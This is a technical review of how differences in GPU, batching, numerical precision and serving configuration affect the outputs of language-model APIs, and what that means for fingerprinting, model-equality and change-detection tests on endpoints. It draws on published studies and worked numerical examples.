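# Robustness of black-box model fingerprinting to differences in hardware, precision and serving configuration

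## Fingerprinting a language model through its API

Fingerprinting a language model means identifying it, or checking its identity, from its replies. This is needed because most people use large models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send a prompt to a provider's servers and get text back. The customer can't see the machines or the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and so has to trust the provider about what is running. One model offered by one provider at one API address is called an *endpoint*. Fingerprinting requires no change to the model, unlike the watermarks that some owners train into their weights so that secret trigger prompts will later expose a copy.

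Hermes 4 405B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, and companies such as Nebius AI sell access to it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent Nebius's endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They detected three changes between August and October 2025. A new type of GPU (the processor that runs the model), lower numerical precision, an update to the serving software or a different model could have caused them, and the method could not distinguish a change of equipment from a change of model. Earlier that summer, the researchers had asked Nebius about other suspected changes, and the company replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details.

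### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $z_i$, at temperature $T$, the probability is

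$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logarithm of this probability at $T=1$ is the token's *logprob*. Temperature controls how much probability goes to tokens other than the most likely one. If there are only two plausible tokens, with logits 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5% at a temperature of 1, and 73% and 27% at 0.1. The formula is undefined at zero, where by convention the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

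At temperatures above zero, the software samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. It may first truncate the list to the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to $p$ (top-p). It may also apply repetition and presence penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the sampling method that most modern serving software uses, called Gumbel-max, which adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum. The noise comes from a generator initialized with a number called the seed. The same logits and seed therefore always give the same token, so when the seed is fixed, any disagreement must come from the logits.

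The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Generation has two phases. During *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores each token's key and value vectors in the *key-value cache*, which the attention mechanism uses to process later tokens. During *decode*, the model generates one token at a time, and each step reads the entire cache and adds one entry to it. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, prefill benefits from large batches and fast computation, while decode does small steps of arithmetic and much of its work is reading the cache from memory.

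Providers process many requests together in a batch because serving one customer at a time would waste most of the GPU. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes the usual method, continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves and a waiting one can enter at every step. Batch size therefore changes with traffic while a reply is being generated. This matters for fingerprinting because batch size affects the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, names varying load as the main reason endpoints give different replies to the same prompt even under greedy decoding.

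### The serving stack and the serving configuration

The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that runs a model's weights. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) describes three main layers. The bottom layer is the GPU, such as Nvidia's A100 or its successor, the H100. The middle layer is the attention backend, the code that computes attention, such as FlashAttention or FlashInfer. The top layer is the inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which manages batches, caches and the division of work among several GPUs. The stack also includes drivers and kernels (small programs that run on the GPU).

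These layers implement the same mathematics but produce slightly different numbers. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. With SGLang and FlashAttention on an A100, the probability of "Yes" was 0.378. With SGLang and FlashInfer on an H100, "Yes" and "No" each had a probability of 0.4999. With the TensorRT-LLM engine and FlashInfer, also on an H100, the probability of "Yes" was 0.562. A customer using greedy decoding would therefore get "No" from the first system and "Yes" from the third, even though the weights are identical.

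The *serving configuration* is the group of settings used to run the model: numerical precision, temperature, truncation, penalties, the chat template (the fixed markup that wraps a user's message) and any default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the message). *Quantization* lowers the precision so that each number takes fewer bits. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers choose most of these settings without documenting them. It also reports an unexpected presence penalty of about 1.5 on the developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B.

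Such settings can make a model look worse than it is. After releasing the open-weight K2 Thinking, Kimi's developers received frequent reports of odd benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, misused decoding settings caused a significant portion of these cases, and the company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode on its own API. Subtler gaps between official and third-party endpoints then appeared across many providers.

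Stack and configuration are hard to separate because each engine has its own defaults. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights, decoding parameters and GPU fixed and changed only the engine. One model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. They attribute such gaps across their experiments partly to numerical drift and partly to engines' default logit processing, which users can correct once they know about it.

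*AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as $\phi(\text{llm}(\cdot,\text{config}),\text{input})$, where $\phi$ is the procedure that turns replies into a fingerprint and the configuration covers the system prompt, sampling parameters and prompting technique. The formula has no term for the GPU or the engine, though the World Cup question suggests that it needs one.

### Four questions under one name

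Researchers use "fingerprinting", or methods close to it, to answer four different questions.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built a tool that identifies which of 42 known model versions an application uses from its replies to as few as eight prompts, with over 95% accuracy. Asking a model its name is unreliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4. Pasquini and colleagues instead look for prompts that produce very different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model when its system prompt or temperature changes.

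A customer who has been told which model an endpoint serves can check that claim by comparing the endpoint with a reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The auditor collects replies from the endpoint and from a trusted source, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. This is stricter than LLMmap's approach, which may still match a quantized copy to the right model name. The two-sample test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints.

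*Has this endpoint changed?* Answering this question means comparing the endpoint's current output with its past output, so the method works for closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have. The hourly letter "x" test was of this kind. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count new hardware or software as a change, on the grounds that any systematic shift in output can break an application or spoil an experiment.

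Wimbauer and colleagues assume the model is known and infer the engine, attention backend and GPU from the text of its replies. A customer who pays for H100s could use this to check that they are getting them. A change of GPU complicates identifying an unknown model, but here the aim is to detect it.

The questions also differ in what the auditor must have.

| Question | Needed from the endpoint | Needed on the auditor's side |
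|---|---|---|
| Which known model is this? | Text | Replies collected beforehand from each candidate model |
| Does it match a reference? | Text; for the tightest checks, a shared seed | Replies from a trusted copy, or the weights themselves |
| Has it changed? | Text, or logprobs where available | Earlier replies or logprobs from the same endpoint |
| Which stack is it running on? | Text | The model, its system prompt, and a test system for every candidate combination |

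*Black-box* methods use only the returned text, *grey-box* methods also use some logprobs, and white-box methods use the model's internals. Logprobs carry far more information per request than the token does, but few providers supply them. When Chauvin and colleagues queried 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. An auditor who holds the weights can learn more from plain text by computing the probability that the genuine model assigns to each token of a reply. If the provider also samples with an agreed seed, most of the remaining randomness is removed, and Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then match exactly between provider and verifier. Greedy requests don't need a seed.

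### False alarms, power and AUC

A test for a match or a change reduces a batch of replies to a score and flags the endpoint when the score passes a threshold. The test's *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an honest endpoint, and its *power* is the probability that it flags one that really differs.

In a made-up example, an auditor tries a test on four endpoints known to be honest, which score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and on four impostors known to serve another model, which score 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the test flags scores above 3.5, it catches all four impostors but also flags one honest endpoint, so its power is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 reduces the false-alarm rate to zero but halves the power. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers plot power against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. This plot is called the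 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the *ROC AUC*, equals the chance that a randomly chosen impostor scores higher than a randomly chosen honest endpoint. In the example, the impostor scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A test with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Gao and colleagues use a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is reasonable for a single audit. But Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour, and a 5% rate per test on that schedule would produce about 227 false alarms a day even if nothing were wrong.

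### Sensitivity against tolerance

In the earlier example, two tokens had logits of 2.0 and 1.9. If a small disturbance raised the second logit to 2.1, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 would rise from 47.5% to 52.5%. Detecting this change would take many hundreds of replies. Under greedy decoding, the reply would switch from the first token to the second.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) build a black-box test on this effect. They call a prompt a *border input* when two or more first tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the model's top choice. They show that the performance of the best possible test for a small change in the weights depends on one signal-to-noise ratio. As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio falls to zero if a single token leads, but grows without limit for almost any direction of change in the weights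 if two or more tokens tie exactly. Border inputs were easy to find on most of the endpoints they tried.

A different GPU also changes the logits slightly. The theorem is about changes to the weights, but either kind of change can flip a near-tie, and the first token alone does not show which one did. The World Cup question is very nearly a border input, and Wimbauer and colleagues use thousands of similar yes/no questions to identify serving stacks. The same kind of prompt is therefore used to detect both altered weights and altered machines. This ambiguity is not a problem for anyone who only wants to know whether something changed, and the 2026 change-detection work aims to detect changes from any cause. But it is a serious problem for a customer who is about to accuse a provider of substituting the model.

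Making a test tolerate hardware differences can also make it less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their test on honest runs from both A100 and H200 GPUs so that it would flag neither. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wider honest range made it hard to detect a provider running at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0. Larger changes, such as 4-bit quantization, were still easy to detect. When provider and verifier both used the same H200 setup, detection was strong again. LLMmap is more tolerant because its prompts are chosen to produce consistent replies across configurations, so it is unlikely to detect a lightly quantized copy.

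The design of the test determines how much sensitivity an auditor must give up to tolerate honest differences in configuration. Mei and colleagues observe that honest settings tend to shift all of an endpoint's replies together, whereas a provider who diverts a fraction of requests to a cheaper model makes individual replies stand out. Their test removes the shared shift before counting the replies that stand out, so it tolerates many honest configurations and can still detect diverted requests.

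*Benign variation* is whatever the auditor decides to accept, so the design of a test cannot settle which endpoints count as honest. Auditors disagree about this. Gao and colleagues count 8-bit weights among the distortions that a test should catch, while Mei and colleagues class endpoints that advertise 8-bit weights as honest. An alarm over such an endpoint is therefore a correct detection by Gao and colleagues' standard but a false alarm by Mei and colleagues'.

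## How hardware, batching and precision change a model's output

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every calculation. The usual format for running large models is bfloat16 (BF16), which uses one of its 16 bits for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, has ten bits for the digits, and the 32-bit FP32 has 23. Because the number of digits is fixed, the available values lie further apart as they get larger. Between 256 and 512, BF16 values are 2 apart, so the format cannot represent 257 exactly.

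The order of addition therefore matters. In (256 + 1) + 1, the first sum is 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds a halfway case to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which here is 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. But 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, which BF16 can represent. Floating-point addition, which computers perform on rounded numbers, is thus not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the result. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

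Real kernels usually avoid the error in the 256 example by keeping the running total in FP32. Near 256, FP32 values are only about 0.00003 apart, so both orders give 258. The GPU then rounds the finished sum to BF16 when storing it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, copied both steps to build a program that reproduces the results of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit. With an FP32 total, the order of addition affects only the last few digits, and the final rounding usually removes the difference but occasionally magnifies it. If one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258, so the inputs to the model's next layer differ by 2.

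### What decides the order of addition

According to Thinking Machines, the kernels that compute a model's logits normally contain no atomic adds, operations that let a GPU's parallel cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Variation in a model's output is commonly attributed to this unpredictable order, which does occur in some other kernels. When the company's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same bits every time.

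Cankaya tested entire models and found the same thing. Repeated runs gave bit-identical logprobs as long as the GPU model, software versions, attention backend, quantization format, number of GPUs and batch size stayed fixed. The logprobs also matched between A100s rented from two cloud companies. The only exception was a kernel for integer-quantized weights that did use atomic adds. Changing the hardware, software or serving settings can still change the result.

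**Batch size** is the condition that changes most often. An A100 has 108 cores that work in parallel. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch, there are too few sums to occupy every core, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, computes them on different cores and adds the partial totals. In matrix multiplication, this technique is called split-K. Adding eight terms as two groups of four and then combining the totals can round differently from adding all eight in sequence. A small batch can also lead the software to use a different instruction on the GPU's tensor cores, its matrix-multiplication units, and each instruction may add terms in its own order.

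A kernel is *batch-invariant* if the result for one request does not depend on how many others share its batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard matrix-multiplication and normalization kernels as lacking this property. The contents of the other requests don't seem to matter. In Cankaya's experiments, the shape of the batch affected the first request's result, but changing the text of the neighbouring requests never did.

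Attention adds a complication because it sums over all earlier tokens. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that processes 32 tokens at a time. A sequence of 128 new tokens fills four blocks. But if 80 of the tokens are already in the key-value cache, and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the other 48, which changes how the sums are grouped. The same prompt can therefore produce different rounding when its beginning is still cached from an earlier request.

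Customers cannot see or control the load on a server, so these differences look random to them. In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct replies, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers replaced the kernels with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 replies were identical, so batching alone had caused the variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluations, regression tests and automated judging commonly assume that greedy decoding is reproducible.

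Changing the batch size doesn't always change the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt to Qwen3-8B gave the same greedy reply when it ran alone, in a batch of 32 or 128 copies, or among 128 mixed requests. The reply differed only in a batch of eight, starting at token 58. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical numbers because the software added in the same order for both. In prefill, batch size stopped making a difference above about 4,000 tokens, while in decode, fewer batch sizes matched as sequences got longer. An auditor who sees no change across a few batch sizes therefore can't assume that the others will match.

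**GPU architecture** changes the order in which numbers are added because software libraries choose different kernels for each architecture and tensor cores add numbers differently from one generation to the next. An A100's tensor core, for example, adds eight products to a running total in one step, after aligning them to a common scale and cutting off the digits that don't fit. Some other operations, such as exponentials, use approximation tables that differ between chips. Wimbauer and colleagues give a calculation on two matrices whose exact answer is 1. In FP32, an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

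Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 with Nvidia's standard library on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven, and the A100 and H100 gave different bits on four. The A100 and H100 matched on the other three only because the library happened to use the same kernel on both. The researchers also examined autotuning, in which software times several candidate kernels and keeps the fastest. Autotuning chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. For one shape, the fastest candidates were so close in speed that repeating the search on the same GPU gave a different choice, so two identical machines can end up with different kernels.

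**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and a step called all-reduce adds the parts, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the sum is grouped. Gond and colleagues note that when GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, the result can depend on both the batch size and a request's position in the batch. A tree-shaped all-reduce with the right settings removes both dependencies. Pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different GPUs, does not split any sums, and Cankaya found identical outputs on one, two and four A100s.

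**Attention backends and kernel versions** can change a model's output because each implementation divides the work differently. FlashInfer, for instance, splits attention sums according to how many cores it needs to occupy. Cankaya measured changes of 1–5% in a model's internal values after major updates to kernel libraries, but one minor update changed nothing on an A100 because it contained no new kernels for that chip. A provider can therefore change its outputs through routine maintenance without changing the model.

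**Expert routing** can turn a small difference into a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can swap one for the other, and the token then passes through different weights. Evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, where developers often generate text with an inference engine and then process it again with a separate training engine. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies routing differences between the two engines as the main source of instability when training these models. Reusing the inference engine's choice of experts during training substantially reduced the disagreement. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*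 (2025) discusses the same remedy and its potential to introduce bias.

### From a rounding difference to a different word

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the leading token's logit is usually far above the others. They matter when the top two logits are close. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so exact logits of 20.05 and 19.97 both round to 20 and tie. A rule in the software then decides which token to output. In Cooper and colleagues' setup, it picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary. Some change-detection tests use border inputs, which are prompts that produce such ties at the first output token.

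Wimbauer and colleagues' question about the 1966 World Cup shows how far the gap between two tokens can move. With only "Yes" and "No" in contention, the gap between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}=\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

| Serving stack | P(Yes) | P(No) | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, FlashAttention, A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 | −0.50 |
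| SGLang, FlashInfer, H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0 |
| TensorRT-LLM, FlashInfer, H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 | +0.25 |

All three gaps are whole multiples of 0.125, as expected for BF16 logits between 16 and 32. Moving from the first stack to the second changed the gap by four steps of 0.125, and moving to the third changed it by two more. The large differences in probability come from only these few rounding steps.

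Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip. Let $v_1$ be the leading token, $z(v)$ the original logit of token $v$, and $\Delta z(v)$ the change in that logit on a different system. If there are no exact ties, the choice changes when, for some other token $v$,

$$\Delta z(v)-\Delta z(v_1)>z(v_1)-z(v)$$

A disturbance changes the top-ranked token only if it raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. Raising both logits equally doesn't change their order.

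To see how replies that change differ from those that don't, Du and colleagues ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16 on the same GPU. The two formats gave different text for 59 of them. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the replies split. In the other 29, the gap between the top two tokens was small or moderate, and the error from earlier steps was enough to overcome it. In the replies that matched, the typical gap was 5.9. The error that had built up inside the model was about the same whether or not the replies matched, so the gap mattered more than the error.

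Once one token changes, the rest of the reply usually diverges, because the model is then effectively continuing from a different prompt in each run. Gond and colleagues tested this by running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches that changed with traffic, generating 512 tokens each. They report details for 80 of the requests. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched throughout. After the first difference, most replies had almost no further run of matching tokens. Comparing whole replies therefore makes a rare change to a single token look like a large one.

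Rounding differences may change a reply's wording without changing its meaning. Du and colleagues ran a programming test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BF16 and FP16, and only 26.2% of the answers were identical token for token. When they executed the code, the two versions' programs either both worked or both failed in 97.6% of cases. Methods that compare exact tokens are therefore much more sensitive to rounding than methods that compare what replies do or mean.

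### How often replies diverge

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurements of this problem in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding and the vLLM engine throughout. They ran each model in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

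Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, varied the most. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The standard deviation of its reply length, averaged over the problems, was about 9,000 tokens. The full ranges are larger than these figures, although other papers often quote them as the full range. For accuracy, the best and worst of the 12 scores must differ by at least 17 points.

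The small number of problems exaggerates the effect, since one AIME answer is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The text was much less stable than the score. More than 90% of the model's MATH500 replies diverged in BF16, often early on, compared with 2.2% in FP32, usually much later. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought, varied less. On AIME'24, its standard deviations were 1.71 points for accuracy and 211 tokens for length, although its replies also had a much lower length limit.

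Yuan and colleagues give an example of a token flipping between runs. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a logit gap of 0.125. In another, a difference of a single BF16 step made the two tie at about 46.6%, and the run continued with "have".

Cooper and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the GPU by running three models on four benchmarks with identical software on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using greedy decoding and BF16. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, with a median of about 85%. On a single GPU, changes in how the software batched requests altered at most about 25% of replies, and none on some benchmarks.

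They also explain these rates by comparing the gap between the top two tokens with the amount by which a change of GPU moves it. Both are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of logits and logprobs. The typical gap was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had gaps below 0.1. The median shift between GPUs was 0.063 nats. Half of all shifts push in the direction that protects the leading token, so the chance of a flip at each position is roughly

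$$p=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pr(\text{gap}<\text{shift})$$

and the chance that a reply of $L$ tokens diverges is $1-(1-p)^L$. For small gaps, the probability of falling below a given size is nearly proportional to that size, with a factor of 0.06 to 0.17 per nat. Taking 0.1 as an example, a shift of 0.063 gives $p\approx0.003$. A 300-token reply would then diverge about 61% of the time and a 1,000-token reply about 96% of the time. Cooper and colleagues used the full distribution of shifts rather than the median. Their predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates, which ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

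This explains why long replies nearly always diverge and why short ones often don't. Extra precision reduces the shift, and a shift ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same models with FP32 arithmetic, the typical shift fell to a few hundred-thousandths of a nat, but up to about 0.5% of problems still diverged.

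The World Cup question is atypical. Its gap moved by 0.75 nats between the first and third stacks, about 12 times the median shift between GPUs in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. Wimbauer and colleagues chose the question to illustrate the effect, and the comparison combines changes of engine, attention backend and GPU.

Above temperature zero, small shifts in probability can affect the output even when the order of the tokens stays the same. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910, with batch sizes from 2 to 16. They ran each configuration 50 times, using general-knowledge questions as both the test prompts and the other requests in the batch. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at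 each position until the runs diverged.

About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred only for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts for all tokens, so the softmax function must cause this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, increasing the gap between their logits by 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but raises a probability of 99% to only 99.1%. Numerical differences are therefore easier to detect with prompts that have several plausible answers than with prompts that have one obvious answer.

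Fu and colleagues found almost the same amount of variation on all four devices and for versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This is the variation within each device as its batches change, so an A100 and an Ascend 910 may still give different probabilities. Cooper and colleagues' results show that even GPUs from the same company give different probabilities.

In the two studies that examined batch size, Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. The difference may come from the kernels that each setup used, since Fu and colleagues ran batches of up to 16 on a single GPU and Yuan and colleagues ran batches of 8 to 32 on two or four GPUs. For now, an auditor has no good reason to assume that a busy server's output varies more than a quiet one's.

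Random sampling reduces the effect of these differences on average scores. Yuan and colleagues repeated some of their tests at a temperature of 0.7, with four replies per problem on MATH500. In BF16, average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.6 points across six combinations of batch size and GPU count.

### Which changes are largest

A long reply will probably diverge under almost any change, so divergence rates are a poor way to rank changes by size. Cankaya instead compared logprobs and internal values on systems that all processed the same tokens. Quantization format and numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU model. Batch size, the number of GPUs in tensor parallelism, and whether the system processed a token in prefill or decode had the smallest effects. The effects were roughly additive, so a provider that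 changes its GPUs and attention backend together will probably cause a larger shift than either change would alone.

Cankaya describes this ranking as rough, and it is based mainly on open-source software running on Nvidia GPUs. Cooper and colleagues' results support one part of it, since changing the GPU altered far more replies than changing the batches. The order could differ for a particular model. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on six models and found that 49% to 100% of replies changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a different first token for every prompt they tested. They suspect that training made some models unusually dependent on BF16, though they did not test this directly.

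Quantizing a model to eight or four bits is a much larger change than switching between two 16-bit formats. If an integer format covers weights between −1 and 1 with evenly spaced values, eight bits give 256 values about 0.008 apart, while four bits give 16 values about 0.13 apart, which makes the rounding errors 17 times larger. Practical formats reduce the error by using a separate scale for each small group of weights, but four bits remain much coarser than eight. Cankaya's ranking puts all quantization formats in one category, so it does not show how much larger the effect of 4-bit weights is in practice.

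Du and colleagues' experiments with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, show that where the errors arise also depends on the number format. For TinyLlama in BF16 and FP16, they recalculated only the final step, from internal values to logits, in FP32, and only when the top two tokens were nearly tied. This raised exact agreement from 41% to 63%. When every linear layer used FP8, the same recalculation gained only one percentage point, because the internal values had already moved too far apart by the final step.

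An 8-bit key-value cache rounds the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, not the weights, so its effect depends on the text so far. If an engine processes the prompt at full precision and quantizes the keys and values only when storing them, the first token of a reply will be unaffected. A test of first tokens alone would then miss the change, but longer replies might reveal it.

### Noise and systematic shifts

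To judge whether a change in output is likely to be honest variation, an auditor needs to know how large it is, whether it repeats when the same prompt is sent again, and whether it shifts replies to many prompts in the same direction.

| Change | Repeats for the same prompt? | Common direction across prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size under varying load | No | No |
| GPU, attention backend or kernel version | Yes, at a fixed batch size | Usually not |
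| 8-bit or 4-bit weights; 8-bit cache | Yes, at a fixed batch size | Little in small tests; larger errors may produce one |
| Temperature or truncation | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties | Yes | Yes, and stronger as tokens accumulate |
| System prompt or chat template | Yes, unless the text itself changes | Often |

Batching comes closest to random noise, and collecting more replies under different loads will average out much of its effect. A different GPU shifts the probabilities for a particular prompt by the same amount whenever conditions are the same, so collecting more replies only makes the shift easier to detect. These shifts look random only across many prompts, because they favour different tokens on different prompts.

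Benchmark scores show the same pattern when precision changes from BF16 to FP16. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered nine correctly only in BF16 and ten correctly only in FP16. Although 19 results changed, overall accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, report a milder case in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps rather than writing one token at a time. On a multiple-choice test, changing the numerical precision altered about 0.9% of answers, while accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points. An unchanged benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the serving stack is unchanged.

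Decoding settings have more predictable effects. Fu and colleagues point out that changing the temperature makes the distribution flatter or sharper but keeps the tokens in the same order, while rounding can reverse the order of two tokens with similar probabilities. Temperature alone therefore does not affect greedy decoding, but under sampling it makes unlikely tokens more or less common across all prompts. Truncation also leaves the greedy choice unchanged, and its clearest sign is that rare tokens are missing from a large sample of replies.

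A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared in the reply. At 1.5, the value Mei and colleagues found on one endpoint, it cuts the odds of a repeated token against a new one to 22% of their original value. The shift is about 24 times the median shift between GPUs, and it always works against repetition. It has no effect on the first token, because nothing has appeared yet, but it affects more of the vocabulary as the reply grows. A one-token test could therefore pass an endpoint whose longer replies are clearly different.

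Default system prompts and chat templates change the model's input, so their effects may not resemble those of rounding. An instruction to be brief, for example, will shorten replies to almost every prompt. But an auditor who checks only whether the tokens match can mistake a small template change for hardware noise. Cooper and colleagues found an example in the Llama 3.2 chat template, which inserts the current date into the system prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, some runs received a different prompt from others. This alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different replies on different GPUs when the replies would otherwise have matched. They then used a fixed date in all the experiments they reported.

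## Recognising which model wrote a reply

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap (released in 2024, published in 2025) for security testers who want to identify the model inside someone else's application without knowing its system prompt or decoding settings. It compares the meaning and style of replies, so it can ignore most rounding differences.

### Sorting replies by meaning

Pasquini and colleagues define a good prompt as one whose replies differ between models but change little when a model's configuration changes. Let $v(q)$ be model $v$'s reply to prompt $q$, let $s(v(q))$ be its reply under configuration $s$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two replies. The average of $d(v(q),v'(q))$ over pairs of models should be large, and the average of $d(s(v(q)),s'(v(q)))$ over pairs of configurations should be small. The researchers collected about 50 candidate prompts, some handwritten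 and some generated by ChatGPT, and chose eight that worked well together. Harmful requests make good prompts because models word their refusals differently but refuse under almost any system prompt. "Who created you?" also works, even when the answer is false, because the false answers differ between models.

An embedding model converts each prompt and reply into 1,024 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network takes these numbers for all eight prompts and outputs one of the 42 model names. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each model, varying the system prompt, the frequency penalty and the temperature (from 0 to 1). Some applications also inserted retrieved documents or asked the model to reason step by step. The network was just over 95% accurate on applications with unfamiliar system prompts and templates,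 and about 90% accurate with only the first three prompts. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused mainly with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version of the same model.

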